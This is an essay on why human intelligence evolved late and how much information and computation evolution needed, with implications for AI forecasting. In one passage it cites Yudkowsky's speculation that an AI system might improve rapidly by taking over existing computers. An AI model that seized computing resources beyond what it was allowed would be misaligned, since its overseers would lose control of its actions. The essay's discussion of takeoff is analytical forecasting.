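Many other primates have hands. Some use sticks to extract termites, and capuchin monkeys smash shellfish open with rocks. According to Shulman, they lack a reliable way to keep such discoveries. A monkey may copy a neighbour, but the group does little active teaching and easily loses the technique. Small human groups have also lost techniques. The people of Tasmania, cut off from the mainland, gave up some methods of fishing.

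How much a group knows depends heavily on how long it remembers its discoveries. Suppose a group of apes invents a useful technique once every 500 years and forgets each technique after 400 years on average. In the long run, it will know an average of 400/500, or 0.8, techniques at a time. If better imitation makes each technique last 40,000 years, the group will eventually know 80 without becoming more inventive. A young ape will then have far more to gain from a brain that learns quickly. Shulman thinks this is roughly what happened to humans. Language and technology increased the benefits of larger brains and longer childhoods, which in turn improved language and technology.

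Other social animals could have benefited from the same process, but natural selection doesn't favor a trait for what an animal's descendants might do with language in a million years. Social species have larger brains on average. Shulman's explanation is that extra brainpower helps them keep track of friends and rivals, though in most species this benefit doesn't favor enough of it to reach language.

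The niche argument fits the known cases well, but its supporters already knew those cases when they devised it. If octopuses had built cities, someone could have argued that eight arms and a soft body made intelligence especially useful. The claims about energy and parental care have stronger support because biologists can test them across hundreds of species. Only one species has developed cumulative technology on the human scale, so nobody can use the same kind of comparison to check which features of its niche were essential.

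Miles, in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024), has a different explanation of why other animals stop short of human intelligence. He argues that complex reasoning requires large cooperative groups, but cleverer primates are better at cheating one another, which keeps their groups small. Humans escaped this limit through what he calls a one-in-a-billion transition. The billion is a count of animal species, which is a poor guide to the odds because most species are insects or other small creatures that were never near the transition, and related species are not independent trials. Miles also claims that selection for intelligence ended once culture held groups together. But selection continues as long as inherited differences affect how many children people raise.

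### How strong selection on human brains was

Animal breeders predict the results of selection with a short formula, which also works for fossils:

R = h² × S

The selection differential *S* is the difference between a trait's average among parents and its average in the whole population, counting each parent once for every surviving child. Heritability, *h*², is the share of the variation in a trait that parents pass on through their genes. The response *R* is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next. If a farmer breeds from cows that give 10 litres more milk a day than the herd average, and heritability is 0.3, their daughters should give about 3 litres more than that average.

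In the human lineage, brain volume roughly tripled in about 3 million years, or 120,000 generations of 25 years. Individual brains vary around the average with a standard deviation of about 10 per cent. As the average grows, a standard deviation grows with it, so the tripling comes to

ln(3) / 0.10 ≈ 11 standard deviations.

The response averages about 0.00009 standard deviations per generation over 120,000 generations. With a heritability of 0.5, the average selection differential is twice that, or about 0.0002 standard deviations. If the population's brains averaged 1,000 millilitres, the parents' brains would have averaged 0.02 millilitres more, which is less than a drop of water.

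The average can conceal a great deal, so it is weaker support than it seems for the claim that selection barely acted on intelligence. In 1979, the geneticist Russell Lande extended the breeder's equation to several traits at once and applied it to brain and body size in mammals. Many genes affect both, so selection on one can change the other. Roseman and Auerbach's *Evolving a Field* (2026) uses the single-trait form of Lande's equation to estimate selection on human brain size, measured as the percentage change in offspring that goes with a 1 per cent change in brain size. Averaged over intervals of 40,000 generations, the result is 0.01, so a brain 10 per cent larger would bring 0.1 per cent more offspring. In the same units, the example above gives about 0.002. Roseman and Auerbach's figure is higher partly because they use rates that count every change as positive, whether brains grew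 or shrank, and they acknowledge that this inflates their estimate.

For a single generation, however, their figure is 1.67, which means that animals with brains 10 per cent larger would have about 17 per cent more offspring. The average in studies of body mass and shape in wild animals is about 0.3, so this would be strong selection, though within the range biologists have observed.

Both figures can be right if selection often changed direction. The larger one comes from the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich's estimate that average brain size changed by 0.15 standard deviations per generation. If every change had been an increase, brains would have tripled in 73 generations, or less than 2,000 years. The tripling took 3 million years, so at that rate nearly all the changes must have cancelled out. With steps of this size, 60,037 generations of increase and 59,963 of decrease would account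 for the tripling. Selection may have favoured larger brains in good centuries and smaller ones in bad centuries. Gingerich's figure is uncertain, because fossils almost never record successive generations and he had to extrapolate from longer intervals. But even if the rate was much lower, there could have been a lot of selection that the long-run average doesn't show.

Selection can also be strong without changing the average much. Roseman and Auerbach think it likely that the best size for a human brain rose gradually and that populations followed it. People with brains far above or below the best size at the time might have left many fewer children, while those slightly above it did barely better than those slightly below. The average differential measures only the imbalance between the two sides. Its small size therefore means that a larger brain gave little net advantage over the long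 run, as Yudkowsky's balance of returns would predict, but brains could still have mattered a lot to survival.

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the increase in brain size. In a small population, the average of a trait can change without selection because some people happen to have more children than others. Roseman and Auerbach calculated how much brain size could have changed this way over 74,000 generations in a population equivalent to 5,000 breeding individuals. The actual increase was 3.4 standard deviations from the change expected by chance, or 2.1 in a model that also allows for new mutations. They conclude that selection was involved, but that the fossils contain no evidence of why people with larger brains left more children.

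Brain volume is also only a rough measure of intelligence. Shulman cites large brain-scan studies in which the correlation between volume and cognitive ability is 0.25 to 0.3. He estimates that doubling the brain would increase its volume by eight standard deviations and raise ability by about two standard deviations. That would move an average person into the top 2 or 3 per cent, but it would also increase the body's energy use by 20 per cent. The estimate assumes that the correlation is causal and holds far outside the range of living people. Yudkowsky notes that childhood nutrition could explain some of the correlation. Selection may also have improved how brains work without making them larger, and this would not be visible in skulls.

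### Evidence for stronger selection

Human brain size increased quickly over evolution compared with that of other animals. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* finds that the australopithecines, the ape-like forerunners of *Homo*, had brains of about the size expected for primates of their weight. When *Homo* appeared around 2.5 million years ago, brain size began to rise steeply relative to body size. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* compares four statistical models of this history. The best combines an upward trend with acceleration and scores –23.38 on a scale where lower is better. A model in which brain size changes without direction scores –14.58. But a model with acceleration and no upward trend scores –21.93, so the evidence for an upward trend is much weaker than the evidence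 for acceleration.

*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* simulates how brains and bodies grow. Random genotypes in the simulation produce a relation between brain and body size much like the one in other primates and mammals, but none develops a brain and body of hominin size. The way bodies grow therefore explains part of the pattern, though hominin brains still required evolution to move a long way from what random variation would produce.

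All of this is consistent with the tiny average from the breeder's equation. Three million years is less than a thousandth of the history of life, but it contains 120,000 human generations, so a change can look abrupt in the fossil record even if it was too slow for anyone to notice in a hundred lifetimes.

The leading explanations for the increase involve other people. According to the social theory, living in larger groups favoured brains that could keep track of allies, debts and threats. *Evolutionary lags* examines how changes in brain, body and group size go together across primates, and van Schaik and colleagues also cite evidence on social bonds, though they note that some researchers dispute it. Such correlations don't establish which change caused the other, since cleverer animals may simply be able to live in larger groups. Cultural theories instead emphasise teaching and accumulated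 skills, as Shulman does. Under either theory, something unusual about one lineage's way of life strengthened selection for intelligence, so selection could have been strong in humans and weak almost everywhere else.

Ancient DNA gives a more direct view of recent selection. In 2024, Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues reported signs of selection at several hundred places in the genome, using DNA from more than 8,000 people who lived in western Eurasia over the past 14,000 years. Gene variants now associated with higher intelligence-test scores, higher household income and more schooling had become more common. This counts against Shulman's impression that the advantages and disadvantages of greater cognitive ability were closely balanced even in recent history.

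This evidence counts only a little, though. Researchers identify these variants in modern industrial societies, and a variant that goes with long schooling today may have helped a Bronze Age farmer for a different reason. Predictions from genes are less reliable in populations unlike the one studied, and migration can look like selection if the statistical correction for it is incomplete. The study also covers only one region, in a period long after brains had reached their modern size. And detectable selection need not be strong. If such a genetic score rose by half a standard deviation in 10,000 years, the response would be 0.00125 standard deviations per generation, which is about fourteen times the long-run average for brain volume but still very slow.

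### What the delay is evidence for

Bayes' rule gives a way to test the step from weak selection to the conclusion that intelligence is easy to find. Let "hard" mean that good designs for intelligence are scarce in the solution space, and "easy" that they are plentiful. The rule is

odds of hard after the evidence = odds before × P(late | hard) / P(late | easy),

where P(late | hard) is the probability that intelligence arrives late if it is hard to find. Suppose that someone starts with even odds and thinks that animals were under strong selection for intelligence all along. Late arrival would then be likely if intelligence were hard to find, say 90 per cent, and unlikely if it were easy, say 10 per cent. The ratio is 9, and the probability of "hard" rises from 50 to 90 per cent.

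If selection for intelligence was weak, intelligence would probably have arrived late whether it was hard or easy to find. If the probability of a late arrival is 90 per cent under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of "hard" stays at 50 per cent. Weak selection therefore removes the delay as evidence for "hard" without making it evidence for "easy". Writers who conclude that intelligence is easy to find because selection seldom favoured it need further evidence.

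In practice, nobody can be certain that selection was weak. For someone who is 70 per cent confident of it, the probability of late arrival if intelligence is easy becomes

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

The ratio is then 0.9/0.66, or about 1.4, and the probability of "hard" rises to 58 per cent. The benefits that van Schaik and colleagues list make it unwise to be much more confident than that about animals in general. The delay is therefore still evidence that intelligence was hard to find, but only weak evidence.

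The speed of the final stage is better evidence that intelligence was easy for evolution to find. Once one lineage had a niche that favored larger brains, it went from an ape's brain to a human one in a few million years. If good designs beyond the ape brain had been very scarce, evolution would have been more likely to stall. But this is evidence only about the final stage, because human intelligence may be a small addition to an ape's brain and still be very hard to evolve from scratch.

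The constraints that held animals back mostly don't apply to computers. In the interview with Patel, Shulman contrasts a longer childhood, whose evolutionary penalty grows exponentially because the animal may be killed before it matures, with a longer training run, whose cost rises roughly in proportion to its length. He also applies Chinchilla scaling, a rule from DeepMind researchers for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training data. By that rule, a brain of human size should receive many millions of years of education. If animals stayed unintelligent mainly because they couldn't sustain large brains and long periods of learning, engineers with enough money can pay for the equivalents of both. Spending more will help much less if the designs for intelligence are scarce.

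### The jump from apes to humans

The same uncertainty about what evolution rewarded affects forecasts of how suddenly AI might improve. Human brains are only three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet humans have travelled to the Moon. If modest changes to a primate brain could make that much difference, modest changes to an AI system might too.

Yudkowsky imagines a mutation that lets the brain do its usual work on 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If further thinking brought no advantage, selection would keep the saving and the brain would shrink. Because hominin brains grew instead, he infers that better algorithms in the brain increased the return on brain tissue, and that more thinking kept bringing more offspring. Economists call the equivalent effect the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, for example, people sometimes buy so much more of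 it that they spend more in total.

But brains would also have grown if the algorithms had stayed the same and the way of life had changed. Cooking could have made more energy available, or teaching could have given children more to learn. Yudkowsky gives another reason to credit the algorithms. He argues that if enlarging an australopithecine's brain fourfold had been enough to make a human, the change would have been much quicker, since organ size responds fast to strong selection. The breeder's equation supports his claim about speed, but he assumes that selection strongly favoured larger brains throughout. If it didn't, we can't infer much from the slow growth about whether size alone would have been enough.

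Yudkowsky concludes that large gains in AI intelligence need not require exponentially more hardware, since hominins made theirs with a fourfold increase in brain size. An AI system might therefore improve greatly by taking over existing computers. Better algorithms and extra hardware also make each other more valuable, so the two could drive each other in a rapid, self-sustaining rise. He thinks something similar may have happened in hominins, but sees very little way to quantify the probability.

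In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that human evolution gives little reason to expect sudden gains in AI. He thought chimpanzees are bad at technology mainly because evolution was not selecting their ancestors for it. Those ancestors depended very little on inventing things or accumulating knowledge to survive, so simple changes that would have made them far better at both could go unused for millions of years. When these abilities began to bring more offspring, selection favored those changes, and the result looked like a jump. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage. Christiano therefore expected them to find the simple improvements early, and AI to advance quickly but without jumping from weak systems to overwhelmingly powerful ones.

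The niche argument favours Christiano's account of the past. In the example of the apes who forget their techniques, a better memory for what others do multiplies the group's knowledge a hundredfold, but natural selection can't favour that memory for benefits that only come later. His forecast also assumes that developers are already selecting for the abilities that will matter most, and they might not be. A company that scores its systems on short, separate tasks could miss a simple change that would let them build on one another's work for months, much as evolution missed improvements in apes.

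Yudkowsky had already considered a related objection in 2013, that humans may outdo chimpanzees mainly because humans are much more numerous and share what they know. In that case, the jump came from crossing a threshold that a species can cross only once, and going from no sharing to a little might matter more than every later improvement. He replies that printing seems to have brought greater gains than writing or speech, which is odd if humans had already crossed the main threshold. He accepts that humans crossed real thresholds, but doubts that so young a species is already 99 per cent of the way past them. His reply makes further jumps plausible, but doesn't show that one is near or that it would be sudden.

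Quintin Pope uses culture to argue against a sudden jump in AI. As Patel reports his argument, people had roughly modern brains 60,000 years ago but began farming only 10,000 years ago, and they spent the intervening years building a culture that could store knowledge. On this view, AI systems get that benefit from the start because they train on human writing and can learn from one another's output, so developers have already used up much of what made the human rise so dramatic. Karpathy partly disagreed, saying in October 2025 that language models still had no real culture of their own and asking why one model could not write a book for the others to read.

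## How much information selection had to find

Weak selection would explain why intelligence came late, but it would not show that good designs for it are plentiful. The size of the human genome may be better evidence. Any design evolution found for an intelligent brain had to be inherited, almost entirely through DNA, and human DNA holds less data than the software on an ordinary phone. In 2010, the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that the brain's design must therefore be manageable. He estimated that the genome would compress to about 50 megabytes, assigned half of that to the brain, and arrived at a million lines of code. Even if his figures are right, a short design may be very hard to find.

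### How much a genome can hold

The human genome has about 3.1 billion bases. Each is one of four letters, and choosing one of four takes two bits, so the whole genome holds at most

3.1 × 10^9 × 2 = 6.2 × 10^9 bits ≈ 775 MB.

Much of the human genome seems to do little. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, cite an estimate that selection detectably acts on less than 15 per cent of it, or about 116 MB at two bits per base. Even in that portion, a base usually carries less than two bits, because another letter would often work as well. But the rest of the genome could still hold a good deal of information in total, spread so thinly that nobody can detect selection at any one site.

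Nobody knows how much of this specifies the brain. Many genes active in the brain also work in other organs, so there may be no clear way to separate out the brain's share. If that share is a tenth, which is only a guess, it comes to about 12 MB, the size of a few photographs.

The biologist P. Z. Myers replied to Kurzweil that the genome contains no description of a brain. Brains develop through interactions among proteins, cells and their surroundings, and the DNA sequence alone doesn't reveal the outcome. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to work out the brain's design from the genome. Proteins fold in a cell without any calculation, but an engineer has to simulate the folding or find a substitute for the protein. Myers's objection doesn't weaken the limit on how much information selection had to find, though, because selection didn't have to invent the chemistry that brains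 share with oak trees.

### How fast selection can add information

Selection may have put far less into the genome than the genome can hold. If a pair of animals has 16 offspring and only two survive to breed, selection can at best pick out one possibility in eight, which is three bits. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a limit of this kind that he first published in 1995. If each pair has *N* offspring on average, a species gains at most about

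log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation

over the long run. He counts information in the animals' traits rather than in their DNA. A population that goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to entirely blue-eyed gains one bit. The limit covers all traits together, so the brain has to share it with the immune system and everything else. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, had estimated that higher animals gained about 10^8 bits, or 12.5 MB, in the 500 million years since the Cambrian began.

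If each pair has four offspring, selection can add at most one bit of information per generation. The human line has gone through about 250,000 generations since it split from the chimpanzees', so selection could have added at most 250,000 bits, or 31 kB. That is about the size of 5,000 words of plain text, and it has to account for upright walking and smaller teeth as well as changes to the brain. Worden concludes that humans share about 99 per cent of their brain design with other primates, and that the human brain differs mainly in having more of the same circuits.

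The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer for species that have sex. In his model, a genome has *G* bits, each either good or bad, and an animal's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation and the fitter half survives. If mutation is the only source of variation, the population gains up to about one bit per generation, in line with Kimura and Worden. With sex, MacKay (2002) derives a gain of about

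0.62 × √(*f*(1 − *f*)*G*) bits per generation,

where *f* is the share of bits that are already good. Wherever two parents differ, a child gets the good bit or the bad one by chance, as if by tossing a coin. In *n* tosses, the number of heads typically differs from the average by an amount proportional to √*n*. Some children therefore end up well above both parents without any new mutation, and selection keeps them. Mutation also makes children differ from their parents, but mostly for the worse.

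If 100 million bits of the genome matter and half of them start out good, the population gains 3,100 bits per generation at first and gets them all right in 25,000 generations, a tenth of the time since the chimpanzee split. Human ancestors didn't start with a half-random genome, so suppose instead that a new way of life made 1 per cent of those bits, or 1 million, wrong. Selection would correct about 620 of them per generation at first and finish in about 3,200 generations, or 80,000 years. Those million bits are 125 kB, four times what Worden's limit allows for the whole period since the split.

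Worden objects that fitness is nothing like a sum of independent parts. A chain of chemical reactions stops if one enzyme fails, and a brain circuit needs many correct connections at once. MacKay had tried a version of his model in which bits come in pairs and a pair counts toward fitness only if its two bits differ. Sex was a handicap at first because it separated bits that worked together, but the sexual population eventually became fitter than the asexual one. A population whose bits worked independently improved faster than either.

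In his own counterexample, Worden imagines a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20 per cent. Only about one animal in 10^12 would have all 40 bits by chance, so the organ has to evolve in stages, say ten stages of four bits, each worth 2 per cent. One animal in 16 has the first stage by chance, and it takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population. Ten stages in a row take 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. Worden can think of no way for sex to speed up the spreading, but his figure is right only if each stage is useless without the one before. If each stage is useful by itself, all ten can spread at once in different animals and sex can combine them in the descendants, so the whole process takes about 130 generations.

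Hledík and colleagues have since proved a more general limit. They measure information by how much selection changes the probabilities of evolution's possible outcomes:

*D* = Σ ψ log₂(ψ/φ),

where φ is an outcome's probability without selection and ψ its probability with it. If selection raises a variant's chance of prevailing over its one rival from 50 to 90 per cent, it has added 0.53 bits. A population of *N* sexually reproducing animals can gain at most 2*NC* bits per generation, where *C* measures how unequally the animals reproduce. If half of them leave 20 per cent more offspring than average and the other half 20 per cent less, *C* is about 0.03. With *N* at 10,000, the limit is 600 bits per generation.

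This limit is higher than the early ones by a factor of *N*, but selection can get near it only by acting weakly on each of very many sites. Chance would eventually leave most sites with a single variant anyway, and weak selection only shifts the odds of which one. Very strong selection spreads a variant through the population in a few generations, which uses up far more of the differences in reproduction for each bit gained. Kimura and Worden had in effect considered only very strong selection. Hledík and colleagues doubt that real populations have come close to the new limit, since some selection is strong and some later reverses.

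| Basis | Bits per generation | Total since the chimpanzee split |
|---|---|---|
| Worden, four offspring per pair | 1 | 31 kB |
| MacKay with sex, 1% of 100 million bits wrong | about 620 at first | 125 kB, complete after 3,200 generations |
| MacKay with sex, half of 100 million bits wrong | about 3,100 at first | 6 MB, complete after 25,000 generations |
| Hledík and colleagues, with the values above | 600 | 19 MB |

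Comparing genomes narrows this range. Human and chimpanzee genomes differ in roughly 35 million single letters, and about half of those changes happened on the human side. At two bits each, the human-side changes come to 4.4 MB. Most of them probably have no effect, and if no more than 15 per cent lie where selection acts, less than 0.7 MB remains. This estimate leaves out longer insertions and deletions, and any information spread thinly over the rest of the genome. Still, even if Worden's 31 kB is too strict a limit, the selected difference between an ape and a human probably fits in a megabyte or so.

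Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007) proposed a related limit on the genome's total content. It argued that selection has to remove harmful mutations as fast as copying errors introduce them, so mammals can maintain at most 100 million meaningful bases, or 25 MB. Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation with sexual reproduction that didn't produce the expected limit, and he added a note advising readers not to cite the calculation. In the comments, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a design can also contain more working parts than selection ever chose, because random bits can become essential once other parts depend on them. The information that selection added may therefore be much less than an engineer would need to describe the result.

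### The genomic bottleneck

Patel's remark to Karpathy that a genome is too small to specify every connection in a brain has numbers behind it. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Naming one neuron out of 302 takes a little over eight bits, so a list of where every connection goes would need about 7 kB, which fits easily in the worm's genome. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, does the same calculation for humans. With 10^11 neurons, naming one takes 37 bits, and for 10^14 connections the list comes to

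10^14 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits.

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2023) estimates that describing just the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, would still take at least 10^15 bits.

The genome must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain rather than a list of connections. A rule as short as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" could wire a simple grid of any size. Real brains also seem to reuse modules. The wiring of the visual cortex is similar to that of the auditory cortex, and neuroscientists have long suspected that the whole cortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit. If so, a larger cortex needs little new genetic information, which fits the small genetic difference between humans and apes.

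Short rules can still produce detailed behaviour. Spiders hunt from birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species digs like its biological parents. More often, the genome provides a structure and experience fills in the details. Young rats form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability to make maps is innate, even though each map is learned. Zador, like Pope, treats evolution as an outer process that sets up the learning within each life.

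He thinks the bottleneck may even help, because short rules have to be general. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of the human one, so ours could biologically have been much larger. His group tried the idea on artificial neural networks by compressing the connection strengths of several standard networks by several orders of magnitude. The networks rebuilt from the compressed versions could perform almost as well as fully trained ones before any further training.

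Learning can't supply everything the genome leaves out. Thirty years last about a billion seconds, so learning would have to set almost four million bits every second to specify the whole wiring list. Much of the exact wiring must be regular or accidental. The bottleneck argument therefore shows that the inherited instructions are short relative to the brain, but not how much a brain needs to learn to become intelligent.

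Language models are similarly divided between a short program and a much larger set of learned parameters. The two main files of nanoGPT, Karpathy's program for training a small language model, total about 600 lines, while the model has over a hundred million parameters. The program also relies on a much larger software library, rather as DNA relies on a cell. Zador argued in 2019 that only a machine structured like a brain could match human abilities. Since then, language models have made great progress in mathematics and programming, with wiring quite different from a brain's and vastly more text than any person reads. This supports the idea that a short learning rule can be enough, but it counts against Zador's view that the rule has to resemble the brain's.

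### Why a short design can be hard to find

Suppose the whole inherited design for intelligence fits in 12 MB. An engineer then knows that she isn't looking for a trillion lines of code, but she can infer very little from the design's length about how long the search will take. For example, a 128-bit encryption key is only 16 bytes long, but there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible keys. A computer that tried a trillion keys a second would need about 5 × 10^18 years on average to find the right one.

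A wrong guess at a 128-bit key doesn't reveal which bits were right. If the lock clicked whenever a bit was correct, anyone could open it in at most 128 tries, even though the key would be just as long. Moravec's shortcut of perfecting a device in groups of parts relies on the same kind of feedback.

The number of acceptable answers matters too. If a design has *L* bits and *M* of the possible designs work, blind guessing takes about

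2^*L* / *M* trials.

An encryption key has *M* = 1. Intelligence surely has a larger *M*, since no two people have the same genome, but nobody knows how much larger. A long design can also be trivial to find. For example, a billion coin tosses produce a string that no program could describe much more briefly, but if any random string will do, the first one works.

Evolution clearly didn't work by blind guessing. One guess for each of the 10^40 creatures in Baum's highest estimate would be enough to find a single working design of only about 133 bits, and even Worden's limit for the human line is almost two thousand times that. Selection must have found most of its information through intermediate designs that already helped, or through parts of the design where many alternatives would work. So the path to humans had many steps that selection could favor. The argument still allows for a few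 steps that gave no such advantage and depended on luck, and a short genome doesn't rule them out.

The history of AI also suggests that a short design can be hard to find. The transformer, the network design that nanoGPT uses, is simple enough to teach in an afternoon, but researchers had been training neural networks for decades before a team at Google published it in 2017. Slow computers explain part of that delay, but researchers also tried many other designs first.

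### Baum and Kosoy on compressed search

In *What Is Thought?* (2004), Eric Baum argues from the small size of the genome that the search was hard. A short program that works in a huge variety of situations must have captured some real structure in the world, and finding such a program usually takes an enormous amount of computation. He sees the genome as such a program, found by a search that tested vast numbers of animals. On his account, people learn quickly because evolution has already done most of the computation. Kepler's description of Mars's orbit is a smaller example. It replaces pages of observations with an ellipse and a rule for the planet's speed, and it took him about five years to find.

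Baum explains why a short genome isn't evidence of a short search, but his argument doesn't establish that the search was long. Genomes may have little functional content for other reasons, such as the difficulty of keeping more of it free of harmful mutations. Some compact rules are also easy to find with good data. For example, a physics student with modern equipment can work out the law of a pendulum in an hour.

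In *Computation complexity of AGI design*, Kosoy goes further and argues that designing a general intelligence from scratch may be practically impossible. The essay conjectures that such programs have a high Levin–Kolmogorov complexity. For any object *x*, this is the smallest value of

*L*(*p*) + log *T*(*p*)

among all programs *p* that produce *x*, where *L* is the program's length in bits and *T* its running time. If we use logarithms to base 2, a search that tries every program takes roughly 2^*L* × *T* steps to reach *x*, so the measure is a reasonable one for blind search. It is much less informative about a search that gets useful feedback along the way. One commenter also objected that engineers want any program that works, whereas the measure concerns a particular one.

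Kosoy then has to explain how evolution succeeded, and why the last stretch from ape to human went so quickly. The essay divides intelligence into an easy module, E, which ordinary selection can improve, and a hard module, H, which contains most of the complexity. In this model, an early version of E first works with a crude substitute for H that handles only a narrow range of problems. Then H appears by luck, on one planet among a vast number. With H in place, improving E is more useful, and selection quickly turns a chimpanzee-like ancestor into a human. Kosoy notes that the model would be less plausible if another important ability, such as the use of hands, had evolved just before H, because the timing would be a suspicious coincidence. Kosoy estimates that hands are about 100 million years old and considers that early enough.

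This weakens the earlier argument that the speed of the final stage shows intelligence was easy to find. We would expect a quick change from ape to human if selection had only easy improvements left to make after one very lucky event. The limits on information don't rule out such an event either. If H needed 200 bits that were useless until all of them were right, it would occupy only 25 bytes, less than a thousandth of even Worden's 31 kB. Yet with one random try at each of 10^40 births per planet, H would appear on only about one planet in 10^20. However, nothing in the genome so far suggests that H exists, and Kosoy calls parts of the argument handwaving.

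Kosoy predicted that engineers would have to copy H from the human brain, because creating a new one would be intractable. This prediction has held up less well. By late 2026, AI systems were proving new mathematical results, though nobody had reverse-engineered a brain. Kosoy could reply that engineers had copied H indirectly, by training these systems on writing by people who have it. A system that learned to reason as broadly without human writing would be much stronger evidence against the model. Programs have learned Go and chess from the rules alone, but those games have a clear score and allow unlimited practice, and nobody has yet done the same for general reasoning.

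## How much computation evolution used

Selection found the design for a human brain by testing animals. Each test lasted an animal's whole life, and its nervous system was working all that time. To repeat those tests on computers, engineers would need enough computation to imitate all those nervous systems. Several writers have tried to estimate the total. They mostly treat it as an upper limit on the computation needed to find such a design, since anyone who could run as much search as evolution did should be able to find what evolution found.

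A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition, and counts total computation. FLOPS means operations per second and measures speed.

### Counting neurons

Baum's range of 10^30 to 10^40 creatures isn't much help in estimating computation, because it covers everything from bacteria, which have no brain to simulate, to whales, which have very large ones. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count neurons. In a genetic algorithm, scoring the candidates usually takes more computation than producing them, and an engineer has to let a brain develop, learn and act in order to score it.

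One estimate starts with the 10^19 insects alive today and gives each the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly. This is generous, since most small insects may have only a few thousand. That makes 10^24 insect neurons, and multiplying by ten to cover tiny crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals gives 10^25. Before farming, there were fewer than 10^7 humans with under 10^11 neurons each, so humans had less than a ten-millionth of the total.

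The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how detailed the model is. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOPS per neuron. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the electric currents through the cell's membrane, takes 1.2 million. Models that divide each neuron into many compartments take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as Hodgkin–Huxley. Models that treat groups of neurons as units can take only 1 to 10 FLOPS per neuron.

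Shulman and Bostrom then imagine replaying a billion years of evolution in a single year, so the computer has to run a billion times faster than life did. If each neuron needs *c* FLOPS, the required speed is

10^25 × *c* × 10^9 FLOPS.

They give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS, but their inputs support only the top of it. At 1 FLOPS per neuron, the least demanding model they mention, the total is 10^34 FLOPS, a thousand times the bottom of their range. Getting 10^31 would require simulating each neuron with only one operation every 17 minutes.

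The printed figure of 10^31 FLOPS is probably a slip, because 10^34 also fits better with Shulman and Bostrom's next remark, that a century of progress would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10^16 FLOPS, and computers had recently been improving tenfold every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would bring them to just under 10^31 FLOPS, which is far short of 10^34 but barely short of the printed figure.

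The choice of one year is arbitrary, and it affects the speed but not the total. A replay that lasts ten years needs a tenth of the speed for ten times as long. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the totals are as follows:

| Model of the neuron | FLOPS per neuron | Speed for a one-year replay (FLOPS) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons as units | 1–10 | 10^34–10^35 | 3 × 10^41 – 3 × 10^42 |
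| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Many compartments | 10^9–10^10 | 10^43–10^44 | 4 × 10^50 – 4 × 10^51 |

The level of detail in the neuron model changes the estimated total computation by ten orders of magnitude on its own. An engineer needs to model only the features of a neuron that affect what the animal does, which favours models that need less computation, but nobody knows exactly which features those are.

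### Cotra's evolution anchor

The best-known estimate is simpler. It comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), which Ajeya Cotra wrote while working for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. Cotra tried to forecast when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as great an impact as the Industrial Revolution. According to Epoch AI, her method treats computing power as a key bottleneck. She estimated the computation needed from several biological quantities, which she called anchors.

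For the evolution anchor, Cotra takes neurons to be about 600 million years old and rounds this to 10^16 seconds. She assumes that the average ancestor did about as much computation as a nematode, a tiny worm such as *C. elegans*, which she puts at 10^4 FLOPS. About 10^21 nematodes are alive at any time, so the total is

10^16 seconds × 10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOPS = 10^41 FLOP.

Six hundred million years is closer to 2 × 10^16 seconds, but a factor of two is unimportant in so rough a calculation.

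The worms are a more sensible choice than they seem. Seven billion human brains, at 10^15 FLOPS each, would together do 7 × 10^24 FLOPS, slightly less than the worms' 10^25. Humans have also been numerous only very recently, whereas tiny worms were probably about as common throughout the period as they are now.

Cotra's figure is close to the low end of the corrected range from Shulman and Bostrom, but this is partly a coincidence, because they count mostly insects and she counts worms. Her 10^4 FLOPS for a worm with 302 neurons comes to about 33 FLOPS per neuron. Applying that rate to Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 neurons for 2 × 10^16 seconds gives 7 × 10^42 FLOP, about 70 times her total.

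Her other anchors are much lower. The lifetime anchor starts from the computation one human brain does by the age of 32, about 10^24 FLOP, which she adjusts upwards because AI systems learn less efficiently than children. The genome anchor assumes a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Three further anchors assume a neural network somewhat larger than a brain and differ in how much time passes before the system gets feedback on its performance.

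| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, feedback within minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

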